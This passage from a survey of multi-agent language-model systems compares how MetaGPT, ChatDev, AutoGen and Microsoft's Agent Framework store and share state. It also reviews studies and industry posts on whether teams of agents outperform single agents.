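ChatDev's version of this experiment comes closer to isolating the role prompt. Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from every system prompt but kept the dialogues and phases. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, a larger drop than after any other change they tried. The deleted text contained more than job titles, though. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the agent wrote only command-line programs. A reviewer told to look carefully for bugs found more than one without a role, whose comments stayed general. The experiment is good evidence that specific instructions help, but it doesn't show what the words "programmer" or "reviewer" add on their own.

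### What the documents record

MetaGPT's documents record some of what the team knows. The requirements document ranks features by priority, and the design lists the files and defines what each class should do. In CAMEL's trading example, only an attentive agent could have caught the two functions that shared a name. In MetaGPT, the Engineer can compare its code with an interface that the Architect has defined. The definition may be wrong, but the Engineer can find it in a known place instead of piecing it together from a conversation.

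Assumptions are harder to find. *3.metagpt中的软件公司智能体 (Architect 角色)*, a developer's walkthrough of the Architect's code, includes a run from December 2024 in which the Architect designs a snake game. The requirements don't mention a web server, but the design includes one, `server.py`, in case the team wants to put the game online. Under "Anything UNCLEAR", the Architect asks whether the game should run on the web. The program saves and publishes this question with the rest of the design, but the code has no step that sends the question to the user or the Product Manager, and no field marks `server.py` as depending on the answer.

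In ChatDev, by contrast, the assistant can ask the instructor a question and get an answer, but the exchange disappears at the end of the phase unless the solution includes it.

Finding the current version of a document is easier. When requirements change, the Architect receives the old design and the new requirements and writes a merged design, which the program saves under the same filename. The project folder is also a repository in Git, which stores successive versions of files, so a person can recover earlier designs saved there. However, the message that announces a design contains its full text, so an agent that received the first design may still have it in memory after the file changes. Neither the message nor the file has a version number that would reveal the mismatch.

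The design format has no heading for rejected options. In the colour-meter example, the Architect explains that Tkinter is simple and powerful enough, but the format doesn't require it to list the other toolkits it considered. A later agent that wants to replace Tkinter cannot tell whether the Architect had already ruled out the replacement. The system can also lose a user's requirements. DeepWisdom's *Incremental Development*, a guide to updating an existing project, warns that the procedure discards some detailed requirements, such as an instruction about what a particular function should do. None of the documented folders is for discarded requirements.

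### "Nobody tracks causality"

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*, accepts that documents with a fixed structure, checked by running code, coordinate agents better than free dialogue. But Meiklejohn objects that although agents publish and subscribe through the pool, "Nobody tracks causality." Meiklejohn compares the pool with Riak, a distributed database that used version vectors. A version vector is a set of counters, one for each writer, attached to each copy of a record. By comparing the counters, a program can tell whether one copy was based on another or whether two writers made changes without seeing each other's.

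Suppose the Architect publishes a design, the Engineer starts coding from it, and the Architect then publishes a correction. The pool now has two designs and some code, but the Engineer's message doesn't identify which design the code follows. The `cause_by` field doesn't distinguish the two designs. It records only the type of action that produced a message, such as writing a design, so its value is the same for both.

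MetaGPT partly addresses this criticism outside the pool, with a file in each project called `.dependencies.json` that records which files depend on which. In the snake-game run, the program saved the design and then added an entry linking it to the requirements document. If the requirements change, a program can use these entries to find the documents that may need an update. But the code for this file (mashenquan, 2023) stores only filenames, so the entry is the same whether the design was written before or after the latest change to the requirements.

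Git fills in part of what is missing. Before writing a design, the Architect's code checks Git for requirements documents that have changed and updates their designs. This works well as long as the agents take turns, as they do in the standard procedure, because each one then usually builds on the latest document. Version vectors would matter more if several agents worked at once, and Meiklejohn points out that nothing in MetaGPT would stop two of them from overwriting each other's changes to a file.

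MetaGPT's source code has a stricter mechanism for lists of tasks. Each task in a plan has its prerequisites, its result, and separate marks for "finished" and "successful". When the program replaces a task, it resets the tasks that depend directly on it, erasing their results and marking them as unfinished. Tasks that depend on it only indirectly keep their old results. This is a limited form of the truth maintenance described earlier, applied to tasks instead of beliefs.

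### Both projects in 2026

MetaGPT remains well known, but work on it has slowed. The catalogue entry *MetaGPT* lists 68,900 GitHub stars and notes slower development in 2026. RepoPilot's *Onboarding* (2026), generated on 20 June, dates the last code change to four months earlier. DeepWisdom calls MetaGPT's software company of agents "a laboratory project" that shows what the framework can do and is not meant for production.

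In June 2024, ChatDev's developers announced MacNet on the project page. It arranges agents in a graph without loops instead of a single chain, so one agent can pass its work to several others. They say it supports more than a thousand agents, which makes it more important to choose what each one passes on.

### The four questions

| Question | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system store a claim apart from its message? | Partly. Requirements and designs are separate files, but claims within them have no entries of their own. | Partly. It extracts each solution from the dialogue and drops the rest. |
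| Does the claim have a status? | No. Requirements have priorities and tests have results, but assumptions are not marked as open or settled. | No. Nothing passed to the next phase shows whether the agents agreed. |
| Does the record link the claim to its evidence? | Partly. Files have links to the files they depend on, and the project keeps test results. | No. Reasons and error messages stay in the dialogue of their phase. |
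| Do those who rely on the claim learn when it changes? | Partly. Changed requirements lead to a new design, which goes to the later roles. | Partly. Later phases receive the new solution, but earlier phases do not reopen. |

MetaGPT passes changes in only one direction. In the code from the snake-game run, the Architect subscribes only to requirements documents. If the Engineer finds during testing that a design cannot work, it can change its own code, but a message about the problem would not prompt the Architect to correct the design. The flawed design then stays in the project folder, and the Architect starts from it the next time the requirements change.

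## AutoGen: group conversation as the method of control

AutoGen, which researchers at Microsoft and three universities released in 2023, is more general than CAMEL or MetaGPT. Programmers create agents and connect them in whatever conversation suits the task, without CAMEL's fixed pair of roles or MetaGPT's company routine. MetaGPT's standard procedure sets the order of roles in advance, whereas in an AutoGen group chat a model usually chooses who acts next by reading the conversation so far. The messages agents write as they work therefore also affect what the team does next.

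### Agents that reply automatically

The basic unit in *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the conversable agent, which sends and receives messages and keeps its own history of them. Its replies can come from a language model, a person, a tool or a mix of these. Two ready-made versions cover many uses. The assistant agent uses a language model, and the user proxy agent asks a person for input or runs the code the assistant has written.

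When an agent receives a message, it automatically replies to the sender unless a stopping condition applies. In one example, a user proxy and an assistant simplify a product of two fractions containing square roots, with no separate controller telling either agent when to act. The user proxy sends the expression, and the assistant answers with a short Python program. The user proxy runs the program and returns the output, 5√42/27. The assistant then replies "TERMINATE", which ends the exchange.

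Wu and colleagues call this way of building software "conversation programming". The programmer decides how and under what conditions each agent produces its replies, and can express both in English or in code. For instance, the assistant's default prompt includes an English instruction to fix the code if the last result shows an error, while a Python setting limits the number of automatic replies.

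A programmer can also have an agent consult others before it answers. In one demonstration, a student's assistant calls a function named `ask_for_expert` when it gets stuck. This opens a second conversation between a human expert and the expert's assistant. Only the last message of that conversation returns to the first, much as ChatDev passes on only the solution from each phase.

The assistant and user proxy solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. Only the pair could run code, so the Python interpreter may account for the whole difference.

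### One round of a group chat

With more than two agents, AutoGen offers a group chat, in which a special agent called the manager repeats three steps:

1. It selects the next speaker.
2. It asks that agent for a reply and collects it.
3. It broadcasts the reply to all the other agents.

The *GroupChat* documentation for AG2, a project that continues AutoGen's original design, gives a small example. One agent announces that its number is 3 and the target is 13. Four other agents can each perform one operation: add 1, subtract 1, double or halve. The manager picks the doubling agent, which replies with 6, and every agent receives that message. The manager then picks the adding agent, and the chat continues until the number is 13. The current number is not stored in a separate field, so each agent reads it from the messages.

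By default, the manager uses a language model to choose the next speaker, based on the conversation and a short description of each agent. A programmer can instead have the agents speak in a fixed or random order, let a person choose, or restrict which agent may follow which. Only the manager sees the descriptions unless the programmer turns on introductions, so an agent may not know, for example, that a tester is in the same conversation.

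Microsoft kept this cycle when it later redesigned AutoGen. In the worked example in Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a user asks which Miami Heat basketball player scored the most points in 2006–07, and how that player's rebounds changed between the next two seasons. A planning agent lists four subtasks. A search agent handles three, and an analyst calculates that rebounds rose 85.98%. The program doesn't mark any subtask as finished. Instead, the planning agent reads the chat, judges that everything is complete, and writes "TERMINATE", which triggers the program to end the chat. The chat also stops after 25 messages to prevent endless loops.

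In this short chat, the mock search tool returns the points of three players followed by an ellipsis. From this partial list, the search agent concludes that Dwyane Wade scored the most, and the planning agent repeats this in its final answer. An agent would have to go back to the search result to notice that the list was incomplete.

In a second version, a few lines of code make the planning agent speak after each turn by another agent to check progress. The planner then restates the finding about Wade and assigns the next two searches again. This helps the other agents keep up, but the progress report is one more message in the thread, and it leaves out the fourth subtask.

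### Inference as part of the design

AutoGen's developers chose to have agents infer the state of the work. Wu and colleagues list "implicit state inference" among the abilities of language models that agents exploit, alongside role playing and coding, and say that the default assistant prompt relies heavily on it. The same prompt covers writing code, repairing it and stopping, so the model has to work out from the conversation which to do next.

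This supports Zhou and Chan's complaint about group chats more firmly than their own remark does, because it comes from the people who built the system. Wu and colleagues present the reliance on inference as a strength, since it lets a simple two-agent chat handle a fairly complex task. They also warn that models do not follow every instruction, and that the rest of the system must handle the cases where they don't.

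The AutoGen paper states that the participants in a group chat "share the same context". The agents have the same text, but they can still draw different conclusions from it. Suppose the three agents investigating the slow website all read that memory stayed flat during a two-hour load test. The code agent may conclude that there is no leak, while the database agent may conclude only that no leak appears within two hours and still consider one possible. Both conclusions are consistent with the message. The manager also has to interpret it, because which of the two agents it calls on next depends on whether it thinks the question is settled. No one can see that the agents disagree unless one of them happens to state its conclusion.

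### The cost of rereading the chat

Each time an agent replies, its model normally reads the whole conversation again. Suppose a chat grows to 100 messages of 300 tokens each. The first reply has no history to read, the second reads one message, and the hundredth reads 99:

300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 300 × 4,950 = 1,485,000 tokens

The agents write 30,000 tokens but read almost 1.5 million tokens of history, not counting instructions and tool descriptions. Only the selected speaker calls its model, so broadcasting doesn't multiply the number of tokens read by the number of agents.

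In Microsoft's example, the prompt for choosing the next speaker includes the full conversation history, so calling a model with it before each reply doubles the total to 2,970,000 tokens. A fixed speaking order avoids these extra tokens. Model providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but the model still has to find the relevant facts in a growing thread.

To write the hundredth reply in this example, an agent reads 29,700 tokens, which fit easily in a current model's context window. But real messages that contain source files or tool output can be many times longer, so programs shorten long histories by dropping old messages or replacing them with a summary.

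Dropping the oldest messages can remove the original request, or an early test that ruled something out. AG2's documentation shows a more drastic cut between consecutive group chats, where the program by default clears the manager's history and carries over only the last message. After the first chat has turned 3 into 13, a second chat can turn 13 into 32 because it needs only the number. It could not undo the last operation, though, because it would have no record of what that operation was.

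A summary keeps more but can still drop a conclusion, as in the slow website example. AG2's current software includes a demonstration in which a summary reduces 18 recorded events to 3. Its tutor agent also writes lasting facts about a teacher's class to a file, which the program inserts into the prompt on every turn, so these facts stay in the prompt even if the summary omits them. However, they are plain bullet points without a status or a link to the message they came from.

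Developers often report trouble of this kind. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,710 online discussions from agent projects. Performance problems, which include lost dialogue history and failures to retain context, made up 25% of the challenges, and problems with ending a task made up another 25.6%. These figures cover many frameworks and count what developers wrote about, so they don't measure how often runs fail.

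### What the 2023 experiments tested

The AutoGen paper includes several small experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Their performance results are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show which parts of a conversation helped.

One experiment used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. An assistant suggested actions and an executor carried them out. This pair succeeded on 54% of 134 tasks on average, the same as ReAct, an earlier single-agent method. Success rose to 69% when a third agent, the grounding agent, supplied basic facts about the household, for instance that one must take an object before examining it.

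The pair had often failed because the assistant treated finding an object as taking it, and so lost track of whether it was holding the object. The grounding agent reminded it of the rule at the start and whenever it produced the same action three times in a row. This trigger is a small piece of explicit state because it depends on a count of repeated actions rather than a judgement that the assistant is stuck.

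The researchers wrote the reminders after studying failed attempts, and they do not say whether those attempts came from the same 134 tasks. They also did not test the reminders on an agent working alone. The result is evidence that well-timed reminders help, but they might have helped as much without a third agent to deliver them.

A second experiment used a system that answers questions about supply chains by writing and running code. A Writer agent writes each program, and a Commander sends it to a Safeguard, which checks whether it is safe to run. Wu and colleagues tested this system on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, and compared it with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if the checker catches most unsafe programs and raises few false alarms. Using a separate Safeguard raised the score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with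 GPT-3.5-turbo.

This is evidence for a separate checker, particularly with a weak model, but not for a shared conversation. The agents' memories were isolated from each other, which Wu and colleagues credit with preventing "shortcuts and hallucinations". A reviewer that has not read the writer's reasoning may be less inclined to accept it. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of giving the reviewer a prompt with only one job.

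Only the third experiment tested the group chat, on 12 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand. One task was to calculate how much a person would have earned by buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest. The group had a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. The manager chose speakers using a prompt that was written as a role-playing game in one version and as a plain description of the task in the other.

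| | Two agents | Group chat, role-play selection | Group chat, task-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Successes, GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Average model calls, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Average model calls, GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Failures to stop, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures to stop, GPT-4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the role-play prompt brings more successes and fewer model calls. The table does show more successes, though a difference of two or three tasks out of 12 could easily be chance. The role-play prompt used fewer calls than the two-agent chat, but task-based selection used the fewest.

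With GPT-3.5-turbo, the two-agent chat succeeded on 8 of the 12 tasks but failed to stop on 9, so on at least 5 tasks the agents produced a correct result and kept talking. Neither group chat had this problem, which suggests that the make-up of a team can affect whether it stops once the task is done. But the groups differed from the pair in several ways, including having a critic and a separate agent for running code, and the pilot cannot show which of these mattered.

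### A chessboard outside the conversation

Another AutoGen application, Conversational Chess, keeps explicit state inside a framework built on conversation. Two players, people or models, announce their moves in ordinary language and may add jokes or taunts. A board agent between them stores the position and the rules.

When a player sends a move, the board agent uses a model to translate the message into standard notation. Ordinary code then checks whether the move is legal. If it is, the program updates the board and the player's message goes to the opponent. If not, the board agent returns an error and the player must try again. The opponent never sees this exchange, so rejected moves stay out of its history. If a player is a model, it also receives the current position before it writes its next message.

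Wu and colleagues removed the board agent to show what it contributes, and instead prompted both players to make sure all moves were legal. Illegal moves then disrupted the game. The paper gives an example but no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Current models would probably make fewer such errors.

Chess is a useful case because the list of moves in the transcript determines the position exactly, and both players have that list. The players still made mistakes because they had to reconstruct the board from it before every move. A longer context window would not have helped, since the games already fit in the window. With a stored board, the players don't have to reconstruct the position, and code can check each new move against it.

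The board agent's model could still misread a message and enter a legal move that the player did not intend, and the rules of chess would not expose the mistake. The board also stores only the position, so if a player has worked out that a kingside attack cannot succeed, that conclusion exists only in messages, if anywhere. Few fields have anything like the rules of chess. A program can check whether a bishop may move to a given square, but it has no such rule for deciding whether a load test has ruled out a memory leak.

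### What became of AutoGen

AutoGen now has two lines of successors. According to AgentWiki, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of its creators, started AG2 in November 2024 as a separate version based on AutoGen 0.2.34. Microsoft was rewriting AutoGen at the time, and AG2 kept the older design.

Microsoft released the rewrite in January 2025. Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* describes it as a complete redesign and says users had struggled with the old architecture and limited debugging tools. Agents now communicate through asynchronous messages, so a sender doesn't have to wait for a reply. Developers can trace messages and save and restore a task's progress.

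In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Agent Framework, which combines ideas from AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, its other toolkit for building agents. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 on 3 April and promised long-term support. Group chat is still one of Agent Framework's standard patterns, as is Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a written ledger. AutoGen no longer gets new features. The project page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, describes it as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework.

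AG2 has since moved away from the group chat too. Version 1 replaces the manager with a hub that agents use to communicate over several types of channel. One type allows exactly one question and one reply, and another lets agents speak in turn. The hub records all messages in a log that a program can replay. AG2 still maintains the old group chat as a separate package, AG2 Classic.

### Saved transcripts and typed state

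The redesigned AutoGen can save a team's state to a file. In a demonstration from Microsoft's *Managing State*, a team writes a three-line poem about Lake Tanganyika, and the program then saves the team's state and resets the team. When asked for the last line, the team cannot recall any poem. After the program loads the saved state, the team answers correctly.

The saved file shown in the documentation holds the thread of messages, each agent's own copy of the messages, and counters for the current turn and the next speaker. If the website team saved its state this way, it could resume the next morning or after a crash with every message intact. But what the team knew would still be implicit in those messages, so an agent would have to work out from them that a memory leak was no longer suspected.

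Microsoft's guide for developers moving from AutoGen to Agent Framework contrasts Agent Framework with GraphFlow, an experimental AutoGen feature that connects agents in a graph but still broadcasts messages to all of them. In the guide's GraphFlow example, a draft passes from a reviewer to an editor if the reviewer's message contains the word "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would also send the draft to the editor.

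In Agent Framework, a workflow is a graph of steps, and each step can be an agent, an ordinary function or another workflow. Messages travel only along connections the developer defines, and each connection accepts a declared type of data. A developer could therefore require the reviewer to return a separate yes-or-no field for the editor's step to check. The reviewer could still give the wrong answer, because the type only restricts the field to yes or no.

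Agents in this framework keep no history between calls unless the developer gives them a session to store it in. A step can save its own data and write named values to a state that other steps can read. Checkpoints record both, along with undelivered messages and the workflow's position. The framework saves checkpoints automatically between rounds of work, so a run can resume from any of them. According to the guide, AutoGen's teams have no built-in checkpointing. They do lack automatic checkpoints, but a developer's own code can save a team, as in the poem example.

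The shared state could hold the website team's table of claims, with columns for status, evidence and owner. But the developer would have to design that table and tell the agents to keep it up to date. The example in Microsoft's guide stores an input and a processed output, and the framework doesn't interpret either.

LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, is built around a state object. Wang and colleagues trace its origin to LangChain's early chains of steps, which coped badly with loops and other tasks that need state. A LangGraph workflow can return to an earlier step, although Wang and colleagues describe its graph as acyclic. A developer defines the state object's fields, such as one for hypotheses and another for completed tests. Each step reads the object and returns updates, and a rule for each field determines whether an update replaces the old value or is added to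 a list. Many simple applications define only a list of messages, however, so their state object is just a transcript.

### Group chat, chessboard and workflow on the four questions

| Question | AutoGen group chat | Conversational Chess | Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system store a claim apart from its message? | No. The thread holds only messages. | Yes for the position, no for plans or judgements. | Only if the developer creates a place for it. |
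| Does the claim have a status? | No. Agents infer it from the thread. | Partly. The board agent accepts or rejects each move. | Only if the developer adds one. |
| Does the record link the claim to its evidence? | No. Any evidence is elsewhere in the thread. | Partly. Code checks each move against the rules and the current position. | Only if the developer adds a link. |
| Do those who rely on the claim learn when it changes? | Partly. Everyone receives each new message but must work out what it affects. | Yes. Players receive the current position. | Partly. Connected steps receive new messages, but the guide describes no alert for changes to shared state. |

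Broadcasting sends every correction to every agent, an advantage that the newer design gives up. If the code agent in a group chat discovers that it ran the load test against the wrong server, its correction reaches the database agent even if no one foresaw that the database agent would need it. In a workflow, the correction follows the connections that the developer drew beforehand. If none leads from the code agent to the database agent, the database agent learns of the mistake only if someone updates the entry in the shared state and the database agent reads it again.

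## Comparing teams of role-playing agents with a single agent

The early tests of CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen rarely compared like with like. CAMEL's two agents could exchange up to 40 messages while the single model gave one answer, and AutoGen's pair could run code while GPT-4 alone could not. When a team wins a comparison like these, its advantage may come from any of four sources:

- the persona, meaning the effect of telling a model that it is, say, a tester
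- tools or information that the single agent lacks
- separate context windows, which let each agent read less text than one agent doing the whole job
- extra computation, including extra checking, since several agents usually write more than one

The persona is the only part of these teams that depends on role-playing. A single agent can have the same tools, work for longer and check its own answers, and a program can give it a fresh context window without assigning it a new role.

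### The persona on its own

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested personas on models working alone. They wrote 162 roles, covering six types of personal relationship and eight fields of expertise, and added them to the system prompts of models from four families. The models then answered 2,410 factual questions and did no better with a persona than without one. Some personas helped in some settings, but each one's effect was largely random, so developers would have little basis for choosing a good one in advance.

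Factual questions are a hard test of whether personas help, because telling a model it is a historian doesn't add to its knowledge of history. Role prompts in agent teams also tend to include instructions as well as a job title, as ChatDev's did, and those instructions would probably help under any title.

Much of the earlier research cannot separate the two effects. *Principled Personas* (2025) lists 21 papers on persona prompting, of which 15 tested only OpenAI models. Its criticisms apply to two of the frameworks described above. CAMEL had a stronger model process the role-players' answers, and MetaGPT had no control without personas. MetaGPT's experiment with smaller teams doesn't replace that control, since removing a role also removed a document.

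### One budget, divided or undivided

Tran and Kiela (2026) tested whether teams outperform single agents only because they use more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, they gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning towards an answer. The questions required linking several facts, such as a film's director, the director's birthplace, and a river that runs through that place. No agent had tools.

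One of their teams was divided by role. A Solver and a Second Solver each tried to answer the question, a Fact Extractor listed the key facts and constraints, and a Skeptic looked for pitfalls. Each had a quarter of the budget, and an aggregator combined their outputs. In another team, the ensemble, several workers without special roles answered independently and a judge picked one answer. Two agents in a third team answered separately and then criticised each other. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions:

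| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Role team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela found that no system could reason usefully with only 100 tokens, so the teams' lead at that budget means little. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was ahead, probably in part because a quarter of that budget is too small for some questions. At 10,000, all four were nearly level, though the single agent used far fewer tokens.

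By then the role team also matched the ensemble, so assigning roles such as Skeptic and Fact Extractor helped no more than adding workers with no special role. This isn't a clean test of roles, since the ensemble also used more random sampling and its judge chose one answer instead of combining several. Results also varied around these averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, debate scored a few points above the standard single agent on the harder questions.

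Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages computed from C cannot reveal more about the answer than C itself. For example, an agent with the full output of a load test can work out anything that a one-line report of the test would have told it.

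However, the inequality concerns the information available to an agent, and a model may not use all of it. Tran and Kiela damaged the text that the agents received and compared a single agent with a team that worked through the question in steps. The single agent was still ahead when random words replaced 30% of the text, but the team was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent kept its lead throughout. A long transcript full of old messages resembles those added sentences more than random words, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that clutter alone justifies a team.

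A team can find the right answer but fail to report it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of the harder questions that the step-by-step team got wrong. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. The single agent made the same mistake on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

### Five arrangements and six kinds of task

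Reasoning questions don't test much of what agents do in practice. The 2023 paper on AgentVerse, a framework that assembles expert roles for each task, made an early comparison of groups with single agents, but it also relied largely on problems that a model can solve without taking any action. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, argue that such problems make teams look better than they are. If five agents each write a short function, a vote can discard a bad one, but a mistake early in a long task can affect every later step.

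Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks that required tools and many steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** Three agents work without contact, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
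- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate for three rounds, and each can message all the others.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

All of them had the same tools and task prompts. There were 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, because one model was unavailable for two of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team |
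|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research a junior analyst might do | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1%, centralised |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7%, decentralised |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4%, decentralised |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1%, hybrid |
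| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0%, independent |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6%, hybrid |

On the finance tasks, the centralised team achieved a relative gain of 80.8% over the single agent. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third read reports on operations. The orchestrator then combined the results. The single agent looked into the same matters one after another and did not get far enough with any of them.

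On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, with relative losses from 39% to 70%. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two agents were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

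Differences on the other four benchmarks were mostly small, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per combination. Across all six, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%.

### Were the budgets really equal?

Kim and colleagues state that single agents and teams had matched budgets, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Other figures in their paper are hard to reconcile with this. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. The two had almost the same overall success rate, so with equal token use they would have had nearly equal scores for successes per thousand tokens, but the paper reports 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. A single agent was also limited to 10 steps, while the three agents in a decentralised debate could take 27 between them.

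The gain on finance tasks may therefore come partly from extra computation. The loss on PlanCraft may have occurred because each agent in a team had too few steps of its own for a task where every step depends on the one before. A smaller total budget is unlikely to be the cause.

The experiment also varied only how agents were connected. Kim and colleagues treat specialisation as a separate design choice, so their results do not show whether an "SEC filings analyst" does better than an unnamed agent with the same assignment. They also left out blackboards, arguing that classical versions rely on structured messages instead of ordinary language.

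The paper's main general conclusion is that teams bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held for 94% of the model and benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The relevant regression term, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but not after a correction for the small number of benchmarks (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate by itself remains significant, but this mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams. Workbench is also an exception to the rule, since the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

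Kim and colleagues also have an equation that predicts which arrangement will do best, and it was right for 87% of the combinations they held back from their own data. They then tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, but it never did. The best team still beat the single agent each time, by 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2 and by 36% to 50% with Gemini 3 Pro, so teams still helped on that task even with better models.

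### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run, rather than how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents (53.4%). The estimated amplification did not help predict success once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658).

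A more useful measure of how well a team tracks what it knows is the rate of "context omission", the paper's term for an agent's failure to use a fact or piece of state that an earlier step established. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. Kim and colleagues attribute the low rate in centralised teams to the orchestrator, which reads and combines the agents' results. An orchestrator can apparently prevent many omissions even if the system stores no separate list of claims.

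More communication did not always help. Hybrid teams gave agents a second route for messages, which also left them with more versions of events to reconcile. In these teams, 12.4% of errors or runs (the paper does not make clear which) involved misread messages, conflicting assignments or agents with different pictures of the current state, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

### June 2025: Cognition and Anthropic disagree

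Developers had been having a similar argument about products. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* by its co-founder Walden Yan. A day later, Anthropic described a multi-agent system it had built for research.

*Cognition / Devin*, a set of notes on the post, sets out the two principles behind Yan's argument. The first is that agents should share full traces, the whole record of what each one did, because an agent that receives only a summary or a single instruction may misunderstand its task. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions. A programmer who writes a function also decides how to name things, which errors to handle and what the code around it should look like, usually without saying so.

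Yan's example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. Each may follow its instructions, but if the background looks like Super Mario and the bird's movement doesn't suit it, the agent that combines them is left with two incompatible halves. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a later session with Yan, compares the problem to a game of telephone. According to the notes in *Context Engineering*, Yan's alternative was one agent working in a single thread, with a specially trained model to compress its history on long tasks.

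Implicit decisions are also a problem for explicit records, because an agent can write down a choice only if it notices that it has made one. The second subagent might have learned from a table of hypotheses and milestones that the background was finished, but not that it was in the style of a different game.

Anthropic's case for teams came from a different kind of work, research. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts three to five subagents to search in parallel. Each subagent receives an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. On Anthropic's internal tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies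 and found the answers, while the single agent searched too slowly and failed.

Agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, while multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches. The 90.2% figure is therefore not evidence that a team does better than a single agent using the same number of tokens. It may show that separate context windows are a practical way to use more tokens, since a single agent's window held only 200,000.

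Anthropic's agents also stored some of what the team knew outside their conversation. The lead agent saved its plan to a memory outside its context window, because the program would cut the history if it grew too long. Subagents could save their results to files so that the lead agent did not have to restate them. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, and some subagents distracted each other with constant updates. Willison wrote in *Anthropic*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, that the post's detail had ended his scepticism about multi-agent systems.

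The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic warned that teams are poorly suited to tasks, such as most coding, in which every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* also notes that both posts are largely about getting the right context to each agent. A search subagent leaves only its findings for others to build on, whereas the next agent after a coding subagent has to fit its own work around the existing code and the implicit decisions in it.

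### What each company has said since

In April 2026, Cognition announced that Devin now used several agents for certain jobs. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises the new advice that several agents may contribute ideas, but only one should write at a time.

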